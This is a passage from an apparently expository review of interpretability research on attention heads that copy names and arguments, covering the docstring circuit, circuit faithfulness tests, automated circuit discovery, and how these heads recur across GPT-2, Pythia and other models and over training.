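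| Where they attend from the last position | Mainly to the indirect object | To all arguments in the definition, most strongly to the right one |
| What they add to the prediction | The attended name | The attended argument |
| What the repeated word indicates | Which name to avoid | Which word comes just before the answer |
| Where the steering information enters | The movers' queries | The movers' queries and keys |
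| Evidence of copying | Path patching, attention and copy scores | Activation patching and attention |

The final step is very similar, and the movers' direct effect is easier to measure in the small model. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 are in its last layer and no MLP follows them, so their output can affect only the logits. In GPT-2, researchers need path patching to isolate the direct effect.

However, Heimersheim and Janiak did not support the label with a copy score. They showed that these heads attend to C and carry information about it to the last position. Copying is the natural explanation, but these results don't show how faithfully the heads would copy other kinds of words, such as names.

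The model selects the answer quite differently on docstrings than on IOI. On docstrings, the repeated argument leads the movers to the word after it, whereas on IOI the repeated name is the one to avoid. The docstring method is closer to the one used on the colored-objects task.

This difference comes partly from how Heimersheim and Janiak designed the prompts. They added arguments so that ruling out repeats would give the wrong answer. Their circuit therefore can't show whether the argument movers also respond to inhibition on ordinary prompts.

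Head 1.2, a duplicate-token head, does something a bit like inhibition. Its output at B in the docstring seems to lower the movers' attention to that copy of B, which makes the model less likely to repeat "size". The effect is small, as altering the head's output at A and B in the docstring lowers the logit difference by 0.12. The head also acts on the movers' keys, whereas inhibition in GPT-2 acts on their queries.

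One could also call the argument movers a kind of induction head. They differ in that they search for the last documented argument instead of the current token, and they skip a comma. The definition of a mover head allows both descriptions because it doesn't specify how the head finds the right word.

### What a different model can show

The docstring circuit supports the claim about role: models trained separately can both end up with late heads that copy a selected word from the prompt. It isn't good evidence for a shared algorithm, since the two circuits select the answer in different ways. It also can't show that GPT-2's name movers also copy argument names, because attn-only-4l is a separately trained model.

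Heimersheim and Janiak also report some initial success in finding similar circuits in three- and four-layer models with MLPs, but they give no details. If this result holds, the role isn't limited to attention-only models.

Showing that the same heads move names in IOI and arguments in docstrings would require studying both tasks in one model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers a suitable setting because it studies OLMo, an open language model, on both a longer version of IOI and a docstring task. It measures how much of the model's behaviour a given number of heads or connections explains.

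### How much the circuit leaves unexplained

Heimersheim and Janiak tested whether the heads they had identified were enough by replacing the output of every other head with its output on an altered prompt.

| Heads left intact | Accuracy on the harder prompts |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 56% |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |
| The circuit: the five heads in the steps above, plus 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2 | 42% |
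| The circuit plus 1.0 | 48% |
| The circuit plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Random guessing | 17% |

The eight heads therefore recover about 64% of the full model's advantage over guessing (25 of 39 percentage points). Heimersheim and Janiak more cautiously describe the circuit as recovering at most half of the model's performance.

The eleven heads can score 58% without explaining everything, because the full model contains heads that lower its accuracy and a partial circuit can match its score by leaving them out. Head 2.2 seems to be one of these. Heimersheim and Janiak compare it to the negative movers in GPT-2 small but didn't investigate it. They also don't fully understand the three extra heads. Head 2.3, for instance, attends about equally to all the arguments in the definition, so it can't be the head that identifies the right one.

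A better test is whether the circuit gives the same answer as the model on each prompt. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* on 10,000 docstring prompts, each with 14 possible answers. The model answered 6,464 correctly. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all heads outside the eight-head circuit with averages, the circuit matched the model's average margin for the right answer almost exactly. But it agreed with the model on only 77.1% of the prompts the model got right, and gave the same wrong answer on only 35.8% of the prompts the model got wrong. When they used outputs from altered prompts instead of averages, the figures were 47.2% and 38.9%.

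So even some of the model's correct answers depend on heads outside the circuit. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a hint of what these heads might be doing. The study combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 altered ones and looked for the pairs where the circuit's predictions differed most from the model's. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same altered prompt, in which one argument was "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word was not in the original prompt. The word must have come from components outside the circuit, because only those ran on the altered prompt. Argument names therefore probably reach the prediction through other components as well as heads 3.0 and 3.6.

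*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the circuit specifies the positions at which each head matters, but Heimersheim and Janiak tested it with the eight heads intact at every position. Scores were low when the heads were intact only at the specified positions, which suggests that important computation also happens elsewhere in the prompt.

### Do automated methods find the argument movers?

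Heimersheim and Janiak found the circuit by hand, so it is useful to check whether methods that don't rely on a researcher's judgement at each step find the same heads. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm called ACDC on the task. It works backwards from the output and removes each connection if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold.

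ACDC kept both argument movers when it cut the model's 1,377 connections to 34. It also kept heads 0.5, 1.4 and 2.0, along with 1.0, the head that most improved the manual circuit. It dropped 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, though 1.2 reappeared in larger circuits. Conmy and colleagues explain that 0.2 and 0.4 aren't relevant when only the argument names change between prompts. Their removal therefore reflects a limit of this comparison and doesn't show that the model can do without them.

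A version of ACDC that optimizes the logit difference kept 98 connections. The resulting circuit had an average logit difference of 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the full model. The eight manually selected heads, with all 464 connections among them, had a logit difference of −0.62. On average, they gave a wrong argument a higher logit than the correct one, although they were right far more often than chance.

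Two other methods support the argument movers:

- *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) altered C in 200 prompts, either by replacing the word or by adding noise to its encoding, and measured the effect of each head in three ways. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 were the only ones that stood out in all six combinations.
- *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) calculates how much each component contributes to later ones. Its circuit includes 3.0, 3.6 and 1.4 but not 2.0, which is surprising because 2.0 marks C as the argument after B. The published list contains 1.4 twice, so the omission may be a misprint.

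These results are good evidence that heads 3.0 and 3.6 matter for the task, but the results aren't fully independent. All the methods use the same model and nearly the same prompts, and Heimersheim also co-wrote the ACDC study. Researchers also use the manual circuit to judge new discovery methods, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) does, so gaps in the circuit can affect how well those methods appear to work.

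### The other functions of head 1.4

ACDC could not detect that head 1.4 has two functions because it treated each head as a single unit across the whole prompt. In the definition, 1.4 acts as a fuzzy previous-token head that also attends to other recent tokens. In the docstring, it acts as an induction head.

Heimersheim and Janiak tested what makes head 1.4 switch by using short sequences in which three random words stood between two copies of a special token. A pure induction head would attend from the second copy to the first word, and a pure previous-token head would attend to the last. When the special token was "param", head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. When it was a comma, the head attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, the head attended only to the start of the text, which suggests it was inactive.

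But the current token only partly explains the head's behavior. Replacing the last of the three words with an equals sign made the head behave like an induction head even at a comma. This could be useful in real code, where a definition may contain default values such as "size=None".

A follow-up study examined head 1.4 outside the docstring task, looking at where it attended from about 5 million positions in 5,000 passages of web text and code from the model's training data. The researchers assigned a simple behaviour to a position only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the head's attention there. Attending to the previous few tokens was the most common behaviour, and inactivity was the second most common. Many positions fitted none of the simple categories.

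The head often attends from the start of an indented line of code to an earlier line with deeper indentation, a behaviour that the docstring experiments had not revealed. To test whether this behaviour and the two known ones matter, the researchers wrote prompts that produce each one, then forced the head to attend to the start of the text at the position where the behaviour occurs.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Prompts | Correct predictions, normal head | Correct predictions, head blocked |
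|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to a line with deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

Even in the last case, the average probability of the right token fell from 0.87 to 0.40. Blocking the head at other positions had little effect. The researchers chose prompts that show each behaviour clearly, so we can't infer from the results how much the head matters in typical code. But they show that the head has at least one important function that the docstring circuit doesn't use.

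The same could be true of the argument movers, since the follow-up study covered only head 1.4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 might copy many kinds of word throughout the training data, or they might do something else when the text isn't a docstring.

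## Do the same heads and roles appear in larger models?

The docstring circuit shows that a separately trained model can develop heads much like name movers, but that model is tiny. Larger models might not use the same heads for different tasks, or might not have movers and inhibition heads at all. So far, the roles seem to persist in larger models more than the sharing of individual heads across tasks does.

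### GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL

In an appendix, Merullo and colleagues repeated the first step of their analysis on the two largest GPT-2 models. They used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits, then listed the ten most important heads for IOI and for colored objects.

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared by the two top tens | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 5 (21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14 and 27.17) | 0.14 |
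| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 0 | 0.08 |

The chance figures are 10 × 10 divided by the number of heads. The figure for GPT-2 Large is a little too low, because all the listed heads are in layers 20 to 32. But two random sets of ten from the 260 heads in those layers would still share only about 0.4 heads on average, far fewer than the five actually shared, all of which are movers.

In GPT-2 XL, the top ten heads for IOI and the top ten for the color task don't overlap. Two unrelated lists would also share no heads about 92% of the time, so the lists are no evidence that the two tasks rely on the same heads. Nine of the ten IOI heads are in layers 35 to 42, while eight of the ten color heads are in earlier layers, 21 to 33.

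However, a head can do the same thing in both tasks without being among the ten most important in each. Merullo and colleagues checked how GPT-2 XL's IOI heads behave on the color prompts. Four of them (35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4) act as movers on both tasks, and 39.9 acts as a negative mover on both. So these heads aren't specific to names, although this doesn't show that GPT-2 XL depends on them to name a color.

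A top-ten list also covers a smaller share of the heads in a larger model, falling from 2.6% in GPT-2 medium to 0.8% in GPT-2 XL. Elhelo and Geva tested the weights of GPT-2 XL and found 71 heads that can copy names, many more than a list of ten can include. Merullo and colleagues suggest that two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads in larger models because these models have more paths from input to output.

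They describe this analysis as preliminary. It covers only direct effects on the logits, and they didn't trace which heads steer the movers in either model. The results therefore support a shared copying role, but they can't show that the rest of the IOI circuit recurs or that content gatherers still control the movers on colors.

### The IOI circuit in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues traced more of the circuit in the Pythia models, but only on IOI. They found name movers, copy suppression heads and inhibition heads in every model they analysed, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, because it doesn't learn the task, and the two largest because of the computing power required.

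At the end of training, the circuit in Pythia-160M follows the same steps as the one in GPT-2 small, but it uses only induction heads to detect the repeated name. The larger Pythia models also use duplicate-token heads.

To measure how well this description fits, Tigges and colleagues calculated what share of the total effect at each step, ignoring sign, comes from heads of the expected kind. For example, they divided the total effect of the inhibition heads on the name movers by the total effect of all earlier heads on them. Name movers and copy suppression heads account for more than 70% of the direct effect on the logits, and the shares for the two earlier steps are generally above 50%.

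This is good evidence that the sequence of steps recurs across sizes, because it covers the links between heads as well as the heads. But the tests for each role are fairly lenient. A head needs a copy score of only 10% to count as a name mover, while the three main name movers in GPT-2 small score above 95%. The heads that detect repetition need only an above-average score on a test with repeated tokens. The labels therefore depend heavily on the path patching.

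All the Pythia models also share an architecture and training data, which could partly explain their similarity. We therefore can't infer from that similarity how far the circuit would recur in a model built differently.

### Do larger models spread the work over more heads?

Tigges and colleagues also counted how many heads and MLPs a circuit needs to reproduce at least 80% of the model's performance. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 on IOI, 0.72 on subject-verb agreement, 0.9 on greater-than and 0.6 on predicting gendered pronouns.

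They interpret this as a diffusion of roles, in which a larger model has more heads doing the same job rather than more specialised heads. This would help explain why the ten heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 XL don't overlap between tasks. If dozens of heads can copy a word, small differences between tasks could change which ten rank highest.

The correlation is only modest evidence for this reading. Pythia has six models in the size range studied, and six unrelated points would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in ten. One of the six is the 70-million-parameter model, which has the smallest IOI circuit but can't do the task. The circuit sizes are also averages over all of training, including the time before the models learned IOI.

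Even if the trend is real, a count of components doesn't show whether the additional ones are more movers, MLPs or heads with other functions. Chance differences between training runs may also matter as much as model size. Across He and colleagues' ten runs of Pythia-160M, the number of heads needed to carry the answer ranged from one to five.

A different measure shows no such trend. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the logit difference on IOI had fallen by 80%.

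| Model | Ablations needed | Layer of the most important head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0 |

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Tigges and colleagues, because the number of heads a model uses can differ from the number it needs. For example, if a model has ten movers that all depend on one earlier head, its circuit has at least 11 heads, but ablating the earlier one is enough to break it.

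Venkatesh attributes the difference between the two families to the design of their attention layers. Each Pythia head has its own query, key and value matrices. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Zeroing a shared value disables six or seven query heads at once in these models, so one ablation in Qwen isn't equivalent to one in Pythia. The two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these causes.

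The results are also weak evidence about name movers in Qwen. A head in layer 0 runs before any other head has written to the residual stream, so inhibition heads can't make it avoid the repeated name. It could be doing something that the model needs for nearly every task. Venkatesh's factual recall results fit this explanation, since ablating layer 0 removed 97% and 93% of the two larger Qwen models' accuracy on facts. The head in layer 23 of the smallest Qwen model is in the right place for a name mover, but its position alone doesn't show that it copies names.

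The measured logit differences were small to begin with, ranging from 0.29 to 0.55 in the Pythia models. A difference of 0.29 gives the correct name only about 57% of the two names' combined probability. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 on the original prompts, so Venkatesh studied a much weaker preference.

The method used to find a circuit can also create an apparent effect of model size. Franco and colleagues compared an older tracing method with their refined one on IOI. Both methods count a component once for each position in the text where it matters.

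| Model | Average circuit size, older method | Average circuit size, refined method |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 |

The Gemma circuit is more than three times as large as the GPT-2 circuit when found with the older method, but almost the same size when found with the refined method, even though Gemma has over ten times as many parameters. One reason may be that Gemma-2 2B has only 208 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. Models can also grow through wider layers and larger MLPs, so parameter count is a poor guide to how many heads could share a role.

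Researchers could test for diffusion directly by counting the heads that pass the same copying and ablation tests in several training runs at each model size. If their number grew faster than the total number of heads, the case for diffusion would be much stronger.

### Other languages and newer models

Some of the best evidence that the roles recur outside GPT-2 and Pythia comes from tests in other languages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*The Same But Different*, 2024) translated the IOI prompts into Chinese and tested BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones.

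They first measured how often each head made a large contribution in each language. The correlation between English and Chinese was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and a control task that requires the past tense of an English verb. Even two quite different tasks therefore use many of the same heads, but the two versions of IOI are more alike. Path patching and tests of each head's function then showed that most of the same heads play the same roles in both languages.

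This is a same-head result because the same model processes both languages. It shows that BLOOM's movers don't depend on English words or grammar. But they are still copying names, so the result doesn't show whether they copy anything else.

Zhang and colleagues then compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of parameters. CPM chose the right name on 84.5% of prompts, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2 small. Using path patching, they still found a similar circuit in both models, with repetition detectors, inhibition heads and name movers. Unlike the Pythia models, these two were trained on entirely different text, so shared training data is a less likely explanation for why the same roles recur.

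Qwen2-0.5B has heads that play a similar role for verbs. Zhang and colleagues gave it sentences in English and Chinese such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where the next word should be "walked" in English but the unchanged verb in Chinese. Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 promote the verb from the first sentence in both languages. Ablating them lowered the right verb in the model's ranking by an average of 142 places in English, and lowered verbs by 202 places in Chinese.

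These heads copy loosely, also promoting other forms of the verb, words with similar spellings, synonyms and even antonyms. The model seems to add the tense separately. Ablating the last MLPs reduced the share of prompts where the right verb ranked first from 58% to 18% in English but barely changed it in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues studied names in BLOOM and verbs in Qwen, so these results support a general copying role but don't show that the same head copies both.

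Most of the evidence from larger models concerns whole circuits. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for ordinary IOI prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that reproduces 93% of the model's logit difference. The same circuit reproduces 76% when letters replace the names and 63% when the prompt mentions a third person. Much of the circuit therefore works without names, as we would expect if it contains general copying components. But we can't tell from a circuit-level score which heads do the copying, or whether the 24% missing on letter prompts is due to movers that work less well on letters.

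The details of the circuit vary more between models than its overall sequence of steps. For example, GPT-2 small's circuits for individual prompts split by the order of the names, but Franco and colleagues found that those in Pythia-160M group mainly by the wording of the sentence. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits separate somewhat by name order, but neither name order nor wording divides them cleanly. An explanation based on GPT-2 small's two groups would therefore not apply directly to the other two models, even though all three solve the task.

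*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studies IOI in a model without attention heads. The model is a 370-million-parameter state space model, a type of recurrent network, and it answers about 96% of the prompts correctly. The paper gives a partial account of its circuit. The model can't contain a name mover head, so at most it could share the algorithm or have another kind of component that copies the name.

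### The changing job of negative movers

Negative movers also appear in several models, but they don't always work against the right answer.

| Model | Heads | Name whose score they lower | Effect on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10.7 and 11.10 | The indirect object | Harmful |
| GPT-2 medium | 19.1 | The repeated subject | Helpful |
| Pythia | Copy suppression heads | The repeated subject | Helpful |
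| CPM-distilled | A copy suppression head | The repeated subject | Helpful |

Tigges and colleagues explain the Pythia result with copy suppression, the mechanism McDougall and colleagues found in head 10.7. Copy suppression acts on words the model already predicts. In Pythia, both names are already likely when these heads run, and the heads respond most to the name that appears more often. The same mechanism can therefore hurt or help depending on what earlier layers have predicted.

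This explanation fits GPT-2 medium less well. Head 19.1 is in a later layer than most of the movers, so the right name should already be more likely when the head runs. If the head responded only to the current prediction, we would expect it to lower that name's score. Instead, it lowers the subject's score, and most of the heads that steer it do not steer the movers.

The other two cases where the head helps are similar. In Pythia-160M, the name movers use the signal from the inhibition heads but the copy suppression heads don't. In CPM, the copy suppression head gets its information directly from the duplicate-token heads. A separate source of information may let these heads attend to one name while the movers attend to the other.

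A model doesn't need to be larger than GPT-2 small to keep the two signals apart. CPM has the same architecture and number of parameters as GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads, and both separate the signals. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 medium can do this because it is larger than GPT-2 small, but differences in training data or in the course of training are at least as plausible as explanations.

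### Models trained only on IOI

These models may have similar circuits because IOI can be solved in only one way, or because training on ordinary text tends to produce copying heads, which the model can then use for IOI. One way to investigate this is to train a model only on IOI.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses a version of the task that contains no ordinary words. Each sequence consists of a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them and a second marker. The model must then predict the name that wasn't repeated. With six names and two patterns, there are only 60 sequences. The models have no MLPs or layer normalisation, and their residual stream has eight dimensions.

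A model with one layer and one head fails. The head attends about equally to the first two names and copies both, so each gets a probability of about 50%. A second head in the same layer is enough for perfect accuracy.

The two heads divide the work differently from the heads in GPT-2. The first still copies both names. The second writes roughly in the direction of the right name minus the wrong one. If $c$ and $w$ are the directions that raise the right and wrong names, the sum of the two outputs is approximately

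$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

The wrong name cancels out, leaving the right one. The match is imperfect because the second head's output also has a component in the direction of both names together.

In GPT-2, inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend. These two heads are in the same layer, so neither can affect the other in this way. Instead, one head copies both names and the other corrects the result.

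A model with two layers of one head each can also solve the task, and its second head does depend on the first. In the 2025 version, removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. Adhikari (2026) instead attributes the connection mainly to the queries and keys. Either way, the first head influences where the second attends, which is closer to what happens in GPT-2.

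So a model can learn the task without developing inhibition heads and selective movers. Their recurrence in GPT-2, Pythia, BLOOM and CPM therefore suggests that something about training on ordinary text favours this arrangement. Adhikari similarly argues that circuits in pretrained models may be more complex than one task requires because the models have to perform many tasks.

The comparison has limits, though. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model could handle a name it hadn't seen. The names also always appear in the same positions. GPT-2 has to handle many more names in sentences of varying length, where a simple correction in a single layer might not work. A useful next experiment would gradually add new names and varied sentences to the training data to see when, if ever, a model trained only on IOI develops heads that select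 a name before copying it.

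## When do mover heads form, and do the same heads keep the job?

Most studies of mover heads examine only finished models, so they can't show whether a head has always done the same job. Researchers can find out by tracking each head by its number across checkpoints saved during training. Tigges and colleagues did this for the Pythia models and found that the name mover role lasted from early in training to the end, but the heads filling it sometimes changed.

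### When name movers appear

Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, covering 300 billion tokens of training. Eleven come from the first 512 training steps, and the other 143 are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart.

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues scored every connection in the model with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that Li and Subramani also used. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried values from an altered prompt. They used only 70 prompts for IOI, but report that using more didn't significantly improve the results.

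To find when the name movers formed, they added up the copy scores of all the heads in each checkpoint's circuit. In models of different sizes, the total rose somewhere between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, as the model began to solve IOI or just before. Copy suppression heads formed in the same period, though at more varied speeds. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens.

This timing fits the idea that name movers produce the ability, but only about four checkpoints fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens, so it is hard to tell whether the heads formed before the ability appeared. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps to study an early period in which Pythia models prefer the wrong name.

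A score can also be wrong about when a head starts to matter. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compared heads' attention patterns with the effect of ablating the heads. In an early OLMo checkpoint, heads that would later attend to the start of the text mattered before they had that attention pattern. The order was reversed in Pythia, where previous-token heads had the pattern at step 512 but not yet the function. The copy score, which ignores where a head attends, could be misleading in the same way.

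Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as Pythia-160M. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how quickly the necessary heads form may limit how fast even a large model can learn the task. They didn't trace circuits in the two largest models, so they couldn't check this where it would be most informative. The shared training data could also explain the similar timing, if models learn the most frequently useful patterns first.

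These dates come from one training run per model size. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied simpler heads, which attend strongly to the previous token, in nine runs at each of four model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged after about 2 billion training tokens in every run, slightly earlier in the larger models, but their positions in the network were much less consistent. If name movers behave similarly, they should form at about the same time in another run, but not necessarily in the same layers.

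### Head 4.6 gains and loses the role

In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, so it had this role for less than a tenth of training. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on IOI held up.

Something similar happened to the model's successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main one, head 5.9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to show more of it.

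Head 4.6 would count as a name mover in Pythia-160M after 20 billion training tokens, but not in the finished model. So a claim that a head is a name mover applies to a particular checkpoint, even within one training run.

We don't know whether 4.6 stopped copying altogether or only stopped copying names. If it was a general copying component, it should have stopped copying colors at the same time. Researchers could test this by computing a copy score for color words at the same checkpoints. They could also check whether the heads that took over from 4.6 copy colors too, or whether different heads took over for each kind of word.

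### Does the algorithm survive a change of heads?

Tigges and colleagues repeated their path patching at successive checkpoints to test whether the model still solved IOI in the same way after its heads changed. For each step of the circuit (movers to output, inhibition heads to movers, and repetition detectors to inhibition heads), they calculated the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected kind. The invented numbers below show how this share is calculated for the step from movers to output, which also counts copy suppression heads, when one mover replaces another.

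| Heads | Effect at an early checkpoint | Effect at a later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.0 (name mover) | 0.1 (unclassified) |
| Head B | 0.8 (name mover) | 0.8 (name mover) |
| Head C | 0.1 (unclassified) | 1.0 (name mover) |
| Head D | 0.4 (copy suppression) | 0.4 (copy suppression) |
| All other heads together | 0.7 (unclassified) | 0.7 (unclassified) |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At the early checkpoint, the classified heads are A, B and D, and the ratio is

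$$\frac{1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4}{3.0} \approx 73\%$$

At the later checkpoint they are B, C and D. The ratio is again 2.2/3.0, or 73%, although the most important mover is now a different head.

Tigges and colleagues calculated these ratios at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M once all the kinds of head had appeared, and at about a third of the checkpoints in the larger models. The ratios generally stayed above 50%, and none shifted dramatically when individual heads changed function.

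This is good evidence that the roles persist, because a step's ratio would have fallen if heads that fit none of the known types had taken it over. But the ratios compare heads only with other heads, so a shift of work from heads to MLPs could go unnoticed.

The ratios can't show that the same heads persist, because the researchers classified the heads again at each checkpoint. To test that, they would have to keep the early list of heads and measure those heads' share of the effect at the later checkpoint. In the invented example, heads A, B and D would account for only 1.3/3.0, or 43%, of the later effect. Reporting both ratios would show how much of the stability comes from lasting heads and how much from replacements.

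### How much of the circuit changes?

Tigges and colleagues also compared the circuits without classifying their heads. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between the components in each checkpoint's circuit and those in the circuits from earlier checkpoints, then smoothed the results to reduce the effect of brief fluctuations. Larger models tended to have higher overlaps and fewer abrupt changes. The circuits in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models were the most volatile.

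Some of this difference may arise because larger models tend to have larger circuits. If a circuit has 10 components and one is replaced, the old and new versions share 9 of 11 distinct components, an overlap of 82%. With 100 components, the same replacement leaves an overlap of 98%. A few borderline components that enter and leave by chance would therefore make a small circuit look much less stable than a large one. The overlaps also include MLPs, so they don't show whether larger models keep the same name movers for longer.

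When the researchers compared each circuit with its version at the end of training, the overlap fluctuated but generally rose. It rose more smoothly when they compared connections, weighted by importance, instead of components. This suggests that the model gradually approaches its final circuit even as individual components join and leave it. But there was no point after which every circuit stayed fixed, and the one for gendered pronouns changed considerably even late in training.

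A circuit can also become more or less consistent across prompts during training. Li and Subramani measured this in OLMo-2-1B by finding a separate circuit for each prompt and calculating what share of its components recur across the task's prompts. This share was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of training.

One possible reason is that the model develops different ways of handling different prompts. That would fit the evidence that GPT-2 small's circuit for IOI depends on the order of the names. But OLMo-2-1B's accuracy on the tasks was around chance for most of training, so many of these circuits come from a model that couldn't yet do the task. Reuse here also means sharing across prompts within a single checkpoint, so the shared components could change between checkpoints even if reuse were high at every one.

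### A similar handover in subject-verb agreement

The best parallel to head 4.6 comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different task: how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". Some heads carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The researchers measured each head's importance in two ways, by replacing its output with an average and by replacing it with its output on a sentence whose subject has the opposite number.

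By step 2,000, Pythia-1B had learned the task and answered 99.0% of the sentence pairs correctly, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. At first, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried nearly all of the information. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important and remained so until the end, with 15.2 as a weaker second route.

The MLP neurons that process the subject were more stable than the heads. At step 8,000, a set of 42 neurons was enough to account for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. By step 18,000, a set of 21 was enough, all from the earlier set, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end. As head 13.7 became more important, many of the neurons associated with 15.7 became associated with 13.7 instead, and for a while some were associated with both.

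Yao and colleagues also examined ten training runs of Pythia-410M. None of the models, including Pythia-1B, had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. Changes like the one in Pythia-160M are therefore unlikely to be specific to a single run, although these heads carry grammatical number rather than names. The researchers do not determine why the changes happen.

### Could self-repair explain the smooth takeover?

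When researchers ablate an important head, other components often compensate immediately, an effect known as self-repair. This happens with the main movers in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair could also keep performance stable when a head loses its function during training, but they didn't test this.

A training update could weaken one mover, and backup movers would then copy more strongly on the next prompt without any change to their own weights. The model's predictions would barely change, so later updates would do little to restore the weakened head. Those updates might then strengthen the backups until they became the main movers.

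If self-repair comes instead from weaker opposition to the movers, as Ahmad and colleagues argue for GPT-2 small, it would partly make up for a lost mover but wouldn't provide a new one.

The handover in Pythia-1B can't have started with self-repair by the new head, 13.7. That head runs before 15.7, so it can't respond to a change in 15.7's output while the model processes a prompt. Its weights must have changed first. More likely, the route through 13.7 grew while the older one still worked, which would also explain why some neurons used both for a time. The older heads may then have become less important because the new route made them partly redundant.

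Either process could explain what happened to head 4.6, since most of the heads in Pythia-160M come after layer 4 and could respond to its loss. One way to tell them apart is to take a checkpoint from shortly before 30 billion tokens, ablate 4.6 and see which heads compensate. If the same heads take over in later checkpoints, self-repair becomes a much more plausible explanation. Researchers could also check whether the new movers were already getting stronger before 4.6 weakened, but the checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, which may be too far to show the order of a sudden change.

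### Do the heads survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions on an entity-tracking task. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

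The researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. They then tested the same 72 heads in the other models by replacing each remaining head's output with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with Llama-7B's 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% | 97% |
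| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with few added weights | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%. This is strong evidence that the same heads still do the job after fine-tuning, because the researchers kept the list of heads from the original model. The ratios for Pythia don't include this test.

The heads most similar to mover heads, which Prakash and colleagues call value fetchers, attend to the right object and carry its identity to the last position. They had the same function in all four models but worked better after fine-tuning. When the researchers put the value fetchers' outputs from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned model.

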